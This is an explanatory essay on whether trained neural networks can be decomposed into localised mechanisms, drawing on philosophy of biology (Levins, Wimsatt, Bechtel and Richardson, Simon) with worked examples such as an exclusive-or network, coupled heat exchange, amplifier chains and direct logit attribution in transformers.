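# Are neural networks decomposable into localised mechanisms? Aggregative, component and integrated systems and the limits of bottom-up explanation

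## What would it take to explain a neural network from its parts?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, which an automatic training procedure sets by repeated trial on examples. Such networks recognise images, predict protein structures and write text. Their developers design the training but almost never understand how the trained network arrives at its output, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out, by looking inside a trained network for the parts and operations that produce a given behaviour and testing the proposed explanations by experiment.

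Researchers who try to explain a neural network from its parts borrow their strategy from biology and engineering. They take the system apart, find out what each part does, and explain the whole from the parts. This works well for a clock but less well for systems in which a part's role depends on everything around it, so philosophers of science distinguish aggregative, component and integrated systems. People disagree about which kind trained neural networks are, partly because they mean different things by "part", "location" and "explanation".

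### Mechanisms, decomposition and localisation

These philosophers use *phenomenon* to mean the behaviour or capacity that someone wants to explain. A *mechanism* is a set of parts and operations, organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. This definition follows *Explanation* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2005), which uses the heart as its example. The phenomenon is the pumping of blood. The main parts are four chambers, which contract and relax, and four valves, which stop the blood from flowing backwards. Organisation matters as much as the parts do, since a heap of the same muscle and valves would not pump blood. The blood has to pass from atrium to ventricle to artery, with a valve at each step, and the chambers have to contract at the right moments, which requires another part, the pacemaker.

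What belongs to a mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) treats this point as obvious but consequential. An explanation of the sound of a heartbeat, for example, would include the valves but leave out much of the muscle.

Structural *decomposition* divides a system into parts, and functional decomposition divides its activity into operations. Scientists often have one without the other. A biochemist can list the reactions by which a cell breaks down glucose without knowing which enzyme catalyses each one, and microscopists described the inner folds of the mitochondrion several years before anyone knew what the folds were for. Not every division yields useful parts. Bechtel and Abrahamsen borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who points out that any system could be diced into cubes, but no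 individual cube would do anything that helps explain the phenomenon. They use the term "working parts" only for pieces that do something explanatory.

*Localisation* joins the two decompositions by assigning an operation to the part that carries it out. It also serves as a check on both. Biologists long suspected that the Golgi apparatus, a structure visible in stained cells, was an artefact of the staining. Albert Claude and George Palade still argued this in 1949, and showed that they could produce similar-looking structures from materials much like the stains. Serious doubts ended after Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell gathers them into packets for secretion. The same worry applies to neural networks, since many of their proposed parts come out of a researcher's method of analysis.

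### What a neural network consists of

The basic unit is the *neuron*, a small calculation with no more than a loose resemblance to a nerve cell. It takes in some numbers x₁, x₂, …, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and applies a fixed function *f* to the total:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice for *f* is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result *a* is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones, and its activations form a list of numbers, or vector.

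A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the idea. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a function called exclusive or. A person chose the weights in this example, but in practice training sets them. The weights start at random values. The training procedure measures the output's error on some examples, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps many times. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) explain in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that a densely connected network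 has a very large number of weights because every connection has its own. Ordinary training rewards low error regardless of whether the network has parts that a person could name.

Seet and colleagues point out that a neuron's position in an artificial network is a matter of bookkeeping and has no physical meaning. A "location" in a network is therefore a place in a list, and a function has a bounded location if a small, identifiable set of neurons or other units carries it out.

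The activations of a layer also define a space with one dimension per neuron, and a network can use any *direction* in that space to carry information. Suppose two neurons carry two quantities, *a* and *b*. The network could give each quantity its own neuron, or it could equally well store a + b in one neuron and a − b in the other. If a = 3 and b = 1, the second method gives the activation vector (4, 2). Neurons in the next layer can use their weights to recover *a* as half the sum of the two activations, which is 3, and *b* as half their difference, which is 1. Each quantity is then spread across both neurons along its own direction, (1, 1) for *a* and (1, −1) for *b*.

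Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector for each one. This vector, called the *residual stream*, is a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. For each token, *attention heads* calculate how strongly to draw on that token and those before it, then add the resulting mixture of information to the token's vector. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary neurons, process each token's vector separately and add the result to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes attention as moving information between positions and MLPs as transforming it within each position.

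After layer ℓ the stream therefore contains

h_ℓ = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h₀ is the vector for the input token and each later term is what a layer added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give this formula and leave out a rescaling step between layers, which for a fixed input only changes how much each term counts. The formula looks like a plain sum of contributions, but each layer takes the running total as its input, so a later term depends on the earlier ones. Components in different layers affect one another in just this way: *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a head in the first layer that adds its output to the stream, where a head in the second layer picks it up. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) adds that each head or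 neuron reads and writes through its own fixed set of directions. No operation in the stream singles out the individual coordinates, Barez and colleagues note, so information may lie along any direction at all.

### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

Someone who has all the weights can calculate the network's output for any input. It might seem that nothing remains to explain.

A person may be able to interpret every part of a system and understand how the parts connect, yet be unable to interpret the whole. A good engineer can know how a transistor switches a current, how transistors make up logic gates and memory, how a processor executes instructions, how a compiler produces those instructions from a program, and how to write a program that trains a neural network. She still cannot say what happens inside the trained network when it labels one photograph a cat and another a dog.

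One real example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. A person might add and carry, but a small transformer trained on the task learned a method built on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers could read any of the network's weights at any time, but according to Sharkey and colleagues, they understood this strategy only in retrospect.

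People do build enormous systems from intelligible pieces and keep the whole more or less intelligible. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, is one example, with tens of millions of lines of code. But programmers chose its pieces, tried to keep the connections between them narrow, and documented what many of them were for. Training does none of this. The transistor example shows only that intelligible pieces don't guarantee an intelligible whole. Some other choice of pieces, at a higher level than single multiplications, might still make a network intelligible.

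According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the norms of mechanistic explanation include that an explanation should contain only what is relevant to the phenomenon and should produce understanding in a reader with the right background. A list of several billion weights does neither. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for getting from the weights to an explanation, which they consider the same for an engine, a piece of software or a neural network: break the thing into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the hypotheses. The standard for success is less settled than the steps, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

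### Features, and how researchers test them

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) notes that the obvious candidates for a network's parts, such as neurons, weights and attention heads, often don't match meaningful functions. Many researchers therefore describe networks in terms of *features*, but authors switch between two senses of the word. For example, *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) first introduces features as interpretable properties that neurons encode, and a few lines later defines them as directions in activation space.

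Williams and colleagues clear this up with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *content* of a representation is what it represents, such as a curve in an image or the Golden Gate Bridge. The *vehicle* is the internal pattern that carries the content. The two have different properties, just as the word "elephant" has no trunk. From here on, a *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, and a *feature direction* is a vehicle that takes the form of a direction in activation space. A network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*.

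Distinguishing these senses also separates two research questions: whether a language model represents its user's age, and which pattern of activations represents it. Answering the first does not answer the second, and the second is the one that bears on decomposition, because only the vehicles of representation, here patterns of activations, are parts of the network.

A pattern must be causally relevant to a property, not just correlated with it. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and that raising or suppressing the activation change the related behaviour. Biologists establish causal relevance by inhibiting a component and observing the effect on the whole, and interpretability researchers have two main equivalents of this method.

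*Ablation* removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value while the rest of the network runs as usual. If the network then loses a capacity, researchers take this as evidence that the part contributed to it, although this inference can be wrong.

*Activation patching* runs the network on two inputs, say "The Colosseum is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is in", and copies an activation from the second run into the first. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, the copied activation carries information that the network uses to tell the cities apart.

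### Three claims that come apart

When people call a neural network decomposable, they may be making any of these claims:

- The network has parts with distinct functions.
- Each function has a bounded location.
- A person can understand the whole from parts studied alone.

Papers differ in which of these positions they rely on. Seet and colleagues hold that the more a system supports localisation, the more interpretable it is. Sharkey and colleagues say the field aims to decompose a network and study "its parts in isolation". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka start from the premise that researchers can understand neurons, and therefore the connections between them. Evidence for one of these positions can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others.

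Functions can be distinct without having bounded locations. The layer whose two neurons hold a + b and a − b carries two separate quantities, a and b, and a later layer can use either without the other. Yet ablating the first neuron turns (4, 2) into (0, 2), from which the next layer recovers a = 1 and b = −1 instead of 3 and 1. Both quantities are wrong because each depended on both neurons. Similarly, a layer of a thousand neurons can spread each of a thousand quantities over all of them, so that no small group carries any one quantity. The direction (1, 1) can fairly be called a location, but this gives up the idea that one could point to a few units as the place where the function is. The example also casts doubt on the link that Seet and colleagues draw between localisation and interpretability, since anyone who knows the two directions can easily read the two-neuron layer.

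Real networks may spread a function more widely still. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, when a chatbot declines a request. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a model towards or away from refusing, but their success with this direction does not show that refusal is encoded only there. The model may also encode it in other layers and components. Philosophical accounts of mechanism allow for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanisms need not be localised, and localisation is a heuristic that scientists sometimes have to abandon.

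Even when each function in a network has a bounded location, studying the parts in isolation is not enough to understand the whole. In the exclusive-or network, the hidden neuron h₁ counts how many inputs are on, and h₂ responds only when both are. If these neurons stay the same and only the weights from them to the output change, the network can compute a different function. With y = h₁ − h₂, the output is 1 when at least one input is on. With y = h₂, it is 1 only when both are. Someone who had studied the two neurons separately could not tell which of the three functions the network computes. That depends on the output weights, which are easy to inspect when there are only two hidden neurons. Even when the weights are known, the effect of one input depends on the other. In the exclusive-or network, switching x₁ on raises the output from 0 to 1 if x₂ is off, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if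 x₂ is on.

Philosophers disagree over whether a mechanism must have parts that one can study alone. Stuart Glennan proposed in 1996 that one should in principle be able to take a part out of its mechanism and consider its properties in another context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement perhaps too strong, because some biochemical mechanisms have parts too short-lived to satisfy it. The minimal definition that many philosophers now accept requires only parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. By that definition, a neural network could contain working mechanisms whose parts are hard to understand on their own.

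## How do philosophers classify systems by what their parts explain?

In his 1970 essay "Complexity", the biologist Richard Levins divided systems into three kinds according to what a person can learn about the whole by examining the parts. Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology who attended Levins's seminar on the subject, argues that the division has become far more important since philosophers of science turned from laws to mechanisms.

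### Aggregate, composed and evolved systems

In an *aggregate* system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts' properties, such as a mean or a variance. Each part affects the whole in the same way, and the parts do not act on one another "in the model". Levins adds this qualification because the parts may interact physically, as long as their interactions make no difference to the question being asked. For example, a theatre audience is an aggregate for questions about its average height, but not for questions about how long it takes to leave through one narrow door, because that depends on who sits where.

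A *composed* system contains different kinds of parts, and its behaviour depends on how they are connected, so statistics of the parts are not enough to explain it. Levins's test is that "the properties of the parts can be completely specified by study in isolation". The parts change the signal that passes through them but don't change how other parts respond. Wimsatt's example is an electronic oscillator, made of a coil, a capacitor and a resistor joined in a loop with a voltage source. None of these oscillates by itself, but an engineer can measure the coil's inductance L and the capacitor's capacitance C on a bench and calculate how the circuit will behave. If the resistance is small, the frequency is about 1/(2π√(LC)), which is about 5,000 cycles per second for a coil of one millihenry and a capacitor of one microfarad.

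Levins wrote that the subsystems of an *evolved* system have evolved together and "are not even obviously separable". Investigators may find it hard to decide what the relevant subsystems are. A simple many-celled organism consists of cells, for example, but for some purposes it is better to treat the cells as partly isolated regions of one organism. Levins identified evolved systems by this difficulty and offered no measurement that would settle the matter. Wimsatt's approach to such systems is to apply several partial decompositions to the same organism, each dividing it differently, then work out how the variables in one affect those in another.

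### Aggregative, component and integrated systems

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), a book about how scientists discover mechanisms, the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson built on Levins's work. They sort systems by how much organisation contributes to the behaviour of both the whole and the parts.

In an *aggregative* system, the organisation of the parts makes no significant difference to the property of interest. Bechtel and Richardson adopt Wimsatt's four conditions for this and give most weight to the requirement that the parts interact as little as possible. They treat aggregativity as a matter of degree. Few interesting systems that change over time are strictly aggregative, although the flow of a fluid and the movement of a herd come close.

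In a *component* system, the organisation is critical for the whole, but each part's behaviour is "intrinsically determined", meaning that it is fixed by factors inside the part. The parts interact, but a researcher can still find out their properties one at a time. In an *integrated* system, the organisation of the whole significantly influences what the parts do. For example, subsystems may correct one another, or a part may depend on feedback to work.

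Their main example of integration is metabolism. Early in the twentieth century, biochemists such as Neuberg and Thunberg described it as a line of reactions, each passing its product to the next. The discovery of coenzymes, small molecules that link reactions at different points along the line, showed that this picture was much too simple. Bechtel, in *Biological Mechanisms*, gives an example from yeast. The pathway that breaks down glucose produces ATP, the cell's energy carrier, but also uses ATP in its first steps. A plentiful supply of ATP therefore speeds up those steps, which leads to more ATP. In normal yeast, an early product of the pathway gives rise to a substance that limits this process by inhibiting the enzyme that makes the product. In a mutant without this inhibition, the first steps run unchecked, and the yeast fails to grow even though it has plenty of glucose and the rest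 of the pathway is intact. Testing the enzyme in a dish would show how it can behave, but its rate in the cell depends on the concentrations of surrounding substances, which other parts of the pathway control.

Many organisms are both evolved systems in Levins's sense and integrated systems in Bechtel and Richardson's, but a system can be one without being the other. In an evolved system it is unclear what the subsystems are, whereas the parts of an integrated system have functions that depend on how the system is organised.

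James Watt's governor for the steam engine has obvious parts and a great deal of feedback. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) describes a spindle on the flywheel with hinged arms that swing outwards as the wheel speeds up. A linkage from the arms closes the steam valve when the wheel is fast and opens it when the wheel is slow. An engineer could test each part on a bench, so the governor is a composed system by Levins's test. However, Bechtel says that he and Richardson call models with this kind of feedback integrated.

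The two-neuron layer that stores a + b in one neuron and a − b in the other shows the reverse. It has no feedback, yet someone who didn't know how it was built would have reason to wonder whether its useful parts are the two neurons or the two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Once the directions are known, each carries one quantity independently of the other.

### Near-decomposability

Bechtel and Richardson identify component systems with what Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, called *nearly decomposable* systems. In these systems, interactions within subsystems are much stronger than interactions between them. As a result, according to Simon, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods and depends on them only in an aggregate way over long periods.

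Four objects that exchange heat make a small example. Objects 1 and 2 form one pair and objects 3 and 4 another. Heat flows between any two objects in proportion to the difference in their temperatures, with a coupling of 1 inside a pair and 0.01 across pairs. The temperature of object 1 then changes at the rate

dT₁/dt = (T₂ − T₁) + 0.01(T₃ − T₁) + 0.01(T₄ − T₁)

and the other three follow the same pattern. Subtracting the equation for T₂ from the one for T₁ gives

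d(T₁ − T₂)/dt = −2.02(T₁ − T₂)

The temperatures of objects 3 and 4 cancel out because they affect objects 1 and 2 equally. A temperature difference within a pair shrinks to 13 per cent of its size in one unit of time. The gap between the two pairs' average temperatures closes much more slowly. Each average moves towards the other at 0.02 times the gap, so the gap closes at a rate of 0.04 and shrinks by only about 4 per cent in the same period.

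| | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ | T₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Time 1 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Time 1, calculated from each pair alone | 82.7 | 77.3 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| Time 50 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Time 1, if the cross-coupling is 1 | 46.0 | 45.3 | 44.5 | 44.2 |

A researcher who studied each pair alone would be wrong by less than a degree and a half at time 1. By time 50 she would be wrong by about 30 degrees, because she would predict 80 for the first pair and 10 for the second. To correct the error, she would need to know only the other pair's average temperature, not how its heat was divided between its two members. This is the aggregate dependence that Simon had in mind.

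If the coupling across pairs is also 1, both rates become 4. Differences within a pair then disappear no faster than differences between pairs, and grouping object 1 with object 3 would be just as good as grouping it with object 2. The calculation from the first pair alone still gives 82.7 for object 1 at time 1, but the true figure is 46.0. In the 1970s Wimsatt suggested describing systems by the ratio of the interactions within subsystems to those between them, which falls from 100 to 1 in this example. Bechtel and Richardson read the ratio as an estimate of the error likely to result from modelling a system as decomposable.

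The strongly coupled objects still pass Levins's test for a composed system. A researcher could isolate any two of them, measure how heat flows between them, and use the results to calculate exactly how all four behave. Strong interaction removes the division into pairs but does not change the law that governs each object. Bechtel and Richardson treat near-decomposability and studying parts in isolation together, but this example shows that parts can be studied in isolation even when the system is not nearly decomposable.

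In *Decomposing complexity*, a doctoral thesis on biochemical pathways, White (2016) argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to look for in a pathway, and that Bechtel and Richardson overstate the trouble that feedback causes. On this view, biochemists who study parts separately need "causal law modularity", meaning that the laws governing a part stay the same when the part is inside the whole. But White finds that the laws of pathways are highly sensitive to context, and concludes that biochemists may often have no justification for studying the parts separately.

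#### Why expect systems to be nearly decomposable?

Near-decomposability makes systems much easier to explain. Bechtel and Richardson illustrate this with a calculation by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Suppose a biologist wants to predict a population's genetic make-up from its earlier make-up, and each gene comes in two versions. If the genes are inherited independently, she needs one number per gene, or ten numbers for ten genes. If they are linked, she must track every combination, and ten genes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which takes 1,023 numbers. People find it hard to reason about more than a few interacting variables, so they have a motive to treat systems as nearly decomposable whether or not they are.

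Simon argued that natural systems are often decomposable because physical forces differ greatly in strength. The energies that hold an atomic nucleus together are around 140 million electron volts, compared with around 5 electron volts for the bonds between atoms in a molecule and around half an electron volt for the bonds that fold a large molecule into shape. A chemist can therefore treat nuclei as fixed units.

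He also told a story about two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by orders. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops. The other builds stable units of ten parts, then joins these in tens, so an interruption loses him only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, the chance of adding 1,000 parts without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. For ten parts it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Simon inferred that complex organisms evolve more readily from stable subassemblies.

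Critics of Simon's watchmaker parable object that watches do not reproduce and that evolution does not assemble organisms piece by piece. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, reply that Simon's point concerns stability under random disturbance. An organism can assemble, regulate and repair causally independent parts without disturbing the others. Networks with dense connections within modules and sparse connections between them also withstand random damage better.

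Levins and Wimsatt reply, more damagingly, that decomposability tends to decline over time. Once parts are together, they can specialise and come to rely on one another. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with most of its energy, were once independent organisms, but now nobody can understand how they work without considering the rest of the cell. Some flowering plants depend entirely on particular insects or birds for pollination, and some of those animals feed only on the plants they pollinate. Bechtel and Richardson conclude that Simon's argument may explain why decomposable systems arise, but gives no reason to think that they stay decomposable.

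### From direct localisation to integrated models

Scientists usually cannot tell in advance which kind of system they have. Bechtel and Richardson therefore treat decomposition and localisation as heuristics, rules of thumb that make a problem manageable by assuming something about its solution. Scientists who use these two heuristics assume that a few operations, with little interaction between them, produce the phenomenon. When that assumption is false, researchers can often learn what they left out from the way the explanation fails, and Bechtel and Richardson think such failures are frequently more informative than successes.

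Bechtel and Richardson find a common sequence in the history of biology and psychology. Researchers begin with *direct localisation*, assigning a whole capacity to one part. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area in the frontal cortex, and many of his contemporaries thought he had found the location of language in general. Bechtel and Richardson say that such simple explanations often guide the first models but seldom survive.

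In the next stage, *complex localisation*, researchers split the capacity into several operations and assign each to a different part. In 1874, for example, Carl Wernicke distinguished several language-related tasks and assigned them to different brain areas. Models of this type usually assume that information flows one way, with each area passing its output to the next. Bechtel and Richardson count a functional unit as localised even if it is scattered through the system.

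Researchers then often discover that later stages affect earlier ones, which leads to an integrated model. For language, Bechtel cites Terrence Deacon (1997), who drew on experiments that disrupted small areas of the cortex with electrical stimulation. Stimulation close to the motor cortex interfered with speech movements, while stimulation further away, in front or behind, affected grammar and meaning. Areas whose disruption had the same effect lay in roughly concentric bands. Deacon proposed that the areas in a band have connections running in both directions and settle together into a stable pattern, which they then pass towards the motor areas.

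Bechtel's clearest example of an integrated model is the map of the macaque monkey's visual system that Felleman and van Essen published in 1991. It contains 32 brain areas and roughly 300 connections between them. That is nearly a third of the 992 possible one-way connections (32 × 31), and most run in both directions. Judged by the number of connections and not their strength, the system is a poor candidate for near-decomposability. But recordings from single cells, and later brain imaging, suggest that some areas process colour and others shape or movement. Bechtel uses the map to argue that mechanistic explanation can work even when the parts of a system interact a great deal. The areas need only what he calls first-order independence, which means that a scientist can state what each one does while allowing that the others modify it.

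Research on neural networks can follow the same sequence. The claim that a single direction controls refusal in a language model is a direct localisation. Doubts about whether refusal is encoded only in that direction are the kind that usually lead researchers to a more complex explanatory model.

### Networks of simple units

The language and visual areas each have their own tasks, however much they interact. In a chapter of *Discovering Complexity* on "emergent" phenomena in interconnected networks, Bechtel and Richardson describe, by contrast, systems made of simple, similar units, none of which performs a recognisable part of the overall task. The units' interactions explain how the system performs the task.

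Their examples include connectionist networks, which many psychologists took up in the 1980s as models of the mind and which are the ancestors of today's neural networks. Smolensky (1988) compared their weights to the program in an ordinary computer and observed that many of these networks "program themselves" by learning. *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* contrasts them with earlier psychological theories. A theory of grammar might contain more than two dozen rules, but each rule stood for something specific and had its own evidence. A connectionist model might contain hundreds of units and thousands of connections, without such an interpretation for each one.

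Decomposition fails here for a different reason than it does in yeast. An enzyme has a function, but the rest of the cell affects how it performs that function. A connectionist unit has a definite response, but the response is not a step in remembering a word or recognising a face. Functional decomposition fails because no list of steps matches the list of units. Povich and Craver describe the same gap in structural terms. They write that a regular network of simple nodes has no nearly decomposable structure between the behaviour of the whole and the activities of the individual nodes. They still count such a network as a mechanism, but one without intermediate levels.

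Learning does not always produce networks like this. Bechtel points to an experiment by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991), who built a system from three separate networks and a gating network that selected which of them would respond to an input. The system had to report either which letter was shown or where it was. During training, a network with no hidden units took over the "where" task and a network with hidden units took over the "what" task, although nobody had assigned the tasks in advance. Because the designers had separated the networks before training, the experiment shows only that learning can distribute tasks among existing networks, not that one densely connected network will divide itself up.

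### What the categories predict about a trained network

Ordinary training adjusts all of a network's weights together, and each category leads to different expectations about the result.

If a trained network were aggregative with respect to its output, swapping its parts would not change that output. The exclusive-or network fails this test. When only the first input is on, its output h₁ − 2h₂ is 1. Swapping the two hidden neurons changes the output to h₂ − 2h₁, which is −2.

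If a network were a component system, a researcher could describe what a part does with the rest of the network removed or held fixed, and the description would still be correct when the whole network runs normally. The researcher could then predict the behaviour of the whole from descriptions of all the parts and the wiring between them. If the network were also nearly decomposable, its units would interact strongly within groups and weakly between them, and an error in one group would take a long time, or many layers, to have a large effect on the others.

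In an integrated network, a part that seemed to detect one thing under one set of conditions would do something else when activity in the rest of the network changed, so a description of that part in isolation would fail in ways that depended on the context. Feedback, Bechtel and Richardson's usual source of integration, is mostly absent while a network processes a single input. Later layers in a feedforward network send nothing back to earlier ones, and the same is true of a transformer reading a fixed text. When a language model writes, there is a loop, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Without such a loop, integration would have to come from parts in earlier layers, or parts working side by side, changing the conditions under which a later part operates.

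Training creates another kind of dependence, because each weight is adjusted to work with the others. Suppose a network has one input x and two successive weights, u and v, so that its output is u·v·x, and training has to make the output 6 when x is 1. At each step, the correction to u is proportional to v, and the correction to v is proportional to u. Starting from u = 1 and v = 1, training in very small steps ends with both weights at about 2.45. Starting from u = 1 and v = 5, it ends with u at about 1.19 and v at about 5.04. Both networks give the right answer, but combining u from the first with v from the second gives an output of about 12.3, and the opposite combination gives about 2.9.

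This is the simplest form of the coadaptation that Levins and Wimsatt described in organisms. Simon's watchmaker argument gives little reason to expect separable parts here, because training does not assemble a network from units that first had to hold together on their own. All the parts are present from the first step, and training tests them only in combination. Yet the small network is still a composed system by Levins's test, because each weight multiplies its input by a fixed number, and anyone who knows both numbers can calculate the output. So joint training does not show that a network's parts are impossible to study separately, but it does give reason to doubt that a part will work in another network, or that the units listed in the program are the ones that divide the task.

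If a neural network belongs to the category of interconnected networks, we should expect to find no description of any single neuron's job. Removing a few neurons should then slightly impair many behaviours rather than abolish one, as removing a component would. This result would still leave open whether groups of neurons, or directions like those in the two-neuron layer, have tasks of their own.

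## Which properties of a network are sums over its parts?

A system, like the theatre audience, can be aggregative for one property and not for another. A network's output can also be a sum over one set of parts and not over another. So anyone who asks whether a neural network is aggregative has to say which property and which parts they mean.

### Four conditions

Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, sets four conditions for a whole to be "nothing more than the sum of its parts". A property is aggregative, relative to a given division of the system into parts, if it meets all of them:

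- The property stays the same when parts change places with one another or with equivalent parts from elsewhere.
- Adding or removing parts may change the amount of the property, but not its kind.
- The property stays the same when someone takes the system apart and reassembles the parts in different groupings.
- The parts do not cooperate or inhibit one another in any way that affects the property.

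Mass is aggregative under every known way of dividing a system into parts. Volume is not, because a solution of salt in water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fails the condition on interaction because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than four separate units would.

Wimsatt calls a property *emergent* if it fails any of the conditions, which means only that it depends on how the parts are organised. The oscillator's frequency is emergent in this sense, although an engineer can calculate it. A network whose behaviour is not aggregative may also have a good mechanistic explanation.

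### A chain of amplifiers

Wimsatt illustrates the conditions with a chain of amplifiers, each of which multiplies a signal by a fixed factor and passes it on. If the factors are 2, 3, 5 and 10, the total amplification is 300, whatever order the amplifiers are in. Removing the amplifier with a factor of 10 reduces the total to 30 but leaves the same kind of property. Grouping the amplifiers into two boxes, one with factors 2 and 3 and the other with 5 and 10, gives 6 × 50, which is again 300.

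Wimsatt counts the total amplification as aggregative even though it is a product. The amplifiers might seem to interact, because an extra one with a factor of 2 adds 300 to a total of 300 but only 30 to a total of 30. But aggregative properties do not have to be literal sums, and the quantity that matters here is the exponent. On the decibel scale, which is logarithmic, the four amplifiers contribute about 6.0, 9.5, 14.0 and 20.0 decibels, which add up to 49.5.

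So far the amplifiers have all been in a single line. Suppose instead that the signal splits into two branches, with factors 2 and 3 on one and 5 and 10 on the other, and the two outputs are then added. The total is now 2 × 3 + 5 × 10 = 56. Swapping the 2 and the 3, or swapping the two whole branches, leaves the total unchanged. But swapping the 3 and the 10 gives 2 × 10 + 5 × 3 = 35. The amplifiers are the same as before, but their positions now matter because they are wired differently.

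Even in a single line, the result holds only for ideal amplifiers, because real ones have a maximum output. Suppose amplifier A multiplies by 10 up to a limit of 5 volts, and B multiplies by 2 up to a limit of 20 volts. An input of 0.1 volts comes out as 2 volts in either order. With an input of 1 volt, the order matters. If A is first, it reaches its limit of 5 volts and B doubles that to 10. If B is first, it produces 2 volts and A then reaches its limit, so the output is 5. Someone who tested the pair only with weak signals would wrongly conclude that the order never matters.

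### Additive over which parts?

The components inside an amplifier can't be rearranged as freely as whole amplifiers can, because they differ from one another and are connected in a particular circuit. A randomly cut piece of a resistor also does not behave like the whole resistor. Total amplification is therefore aggregative over amplifiers but not over the components inside them.

Wimsatt finds the same thing in genetics. Suppose half of a population's copies of some chromosome carry versions A and B of two genes, and the other half carry versions a and b. Each version has a frequency of one half, so a biologist who treated the genes as independent parts would expect a quarter of the copies to carry both A and B, but half of them do. Treating whole chromosomes as the parts removes this error, although Wimsatt adds that even chromosomes only partly meet the conditions.

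The exclusive-or network, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂, is small enough to test completely.

| x₁ | x₂ | term from h₁ | term from h₂ | output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

If the parts are the two hidden neurons, each taken with its output weight, the output is the sum of two terms, h₁ and −2h₂. The terms can be added in either order, and removing the second raises the output by 2h₂ whatever the value of h₁. By Wimsatt's conditions, the output is aggregative over these parts. Each part must include the output weight because the neurons alone fail the condition on swapping.

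Now let the parts be the two inputs. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 changes y by +1 when x₂ is 0, and by −1 when x₂ is 1. No formula of the form "a number that depends on x₁ plus a number that depends on x₂" can match this, because the first number would have to rise by 1 and also fall by 1. For inputs of 0 and 1 the correct formula is

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

and its last term belongs to neither input alone. The inputs do pass the condition on swapping, since exchanging x₁ and x₂ never changes y. They fail the one on number as well as the one on interaction. If both hidden neurons also receive a third input and all three are on, then h₁ = 3, h₂ = 2 and y = −1, which is not an answer to any question about exclusive or.

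So the same output is additive over the weighted hidden neurons but not over the inputs. The inputs interact inside the ReLUs, before the last layer adds its two terms, so a researcher who looked only at that layer would see only a sum.

### Splitting a transformer's answer exactly

Transformers have a last step of the same kind, on a much larger scale. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. It calculates the logits from the final residual stream, which is the sum of the input token's vector e, the outputs aᵢ of the attention heads and the outputs mₗ of the MLPs. Many models first divide this sum by its root mean square, ρ, a measure of the vector's overall size. The difference between the logits of two tokens is then

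(w·e + Σ w·aᵢ + Σ w·mₗ) / ρ

where w is a fixed vector for that pair of tokens, and w·aᵢ measures how far a head's output points along it. Once a run is finished, ρ is just a number, and the difference splits exactly into one contribution per component. Researchers call this *direct logit attribution*.

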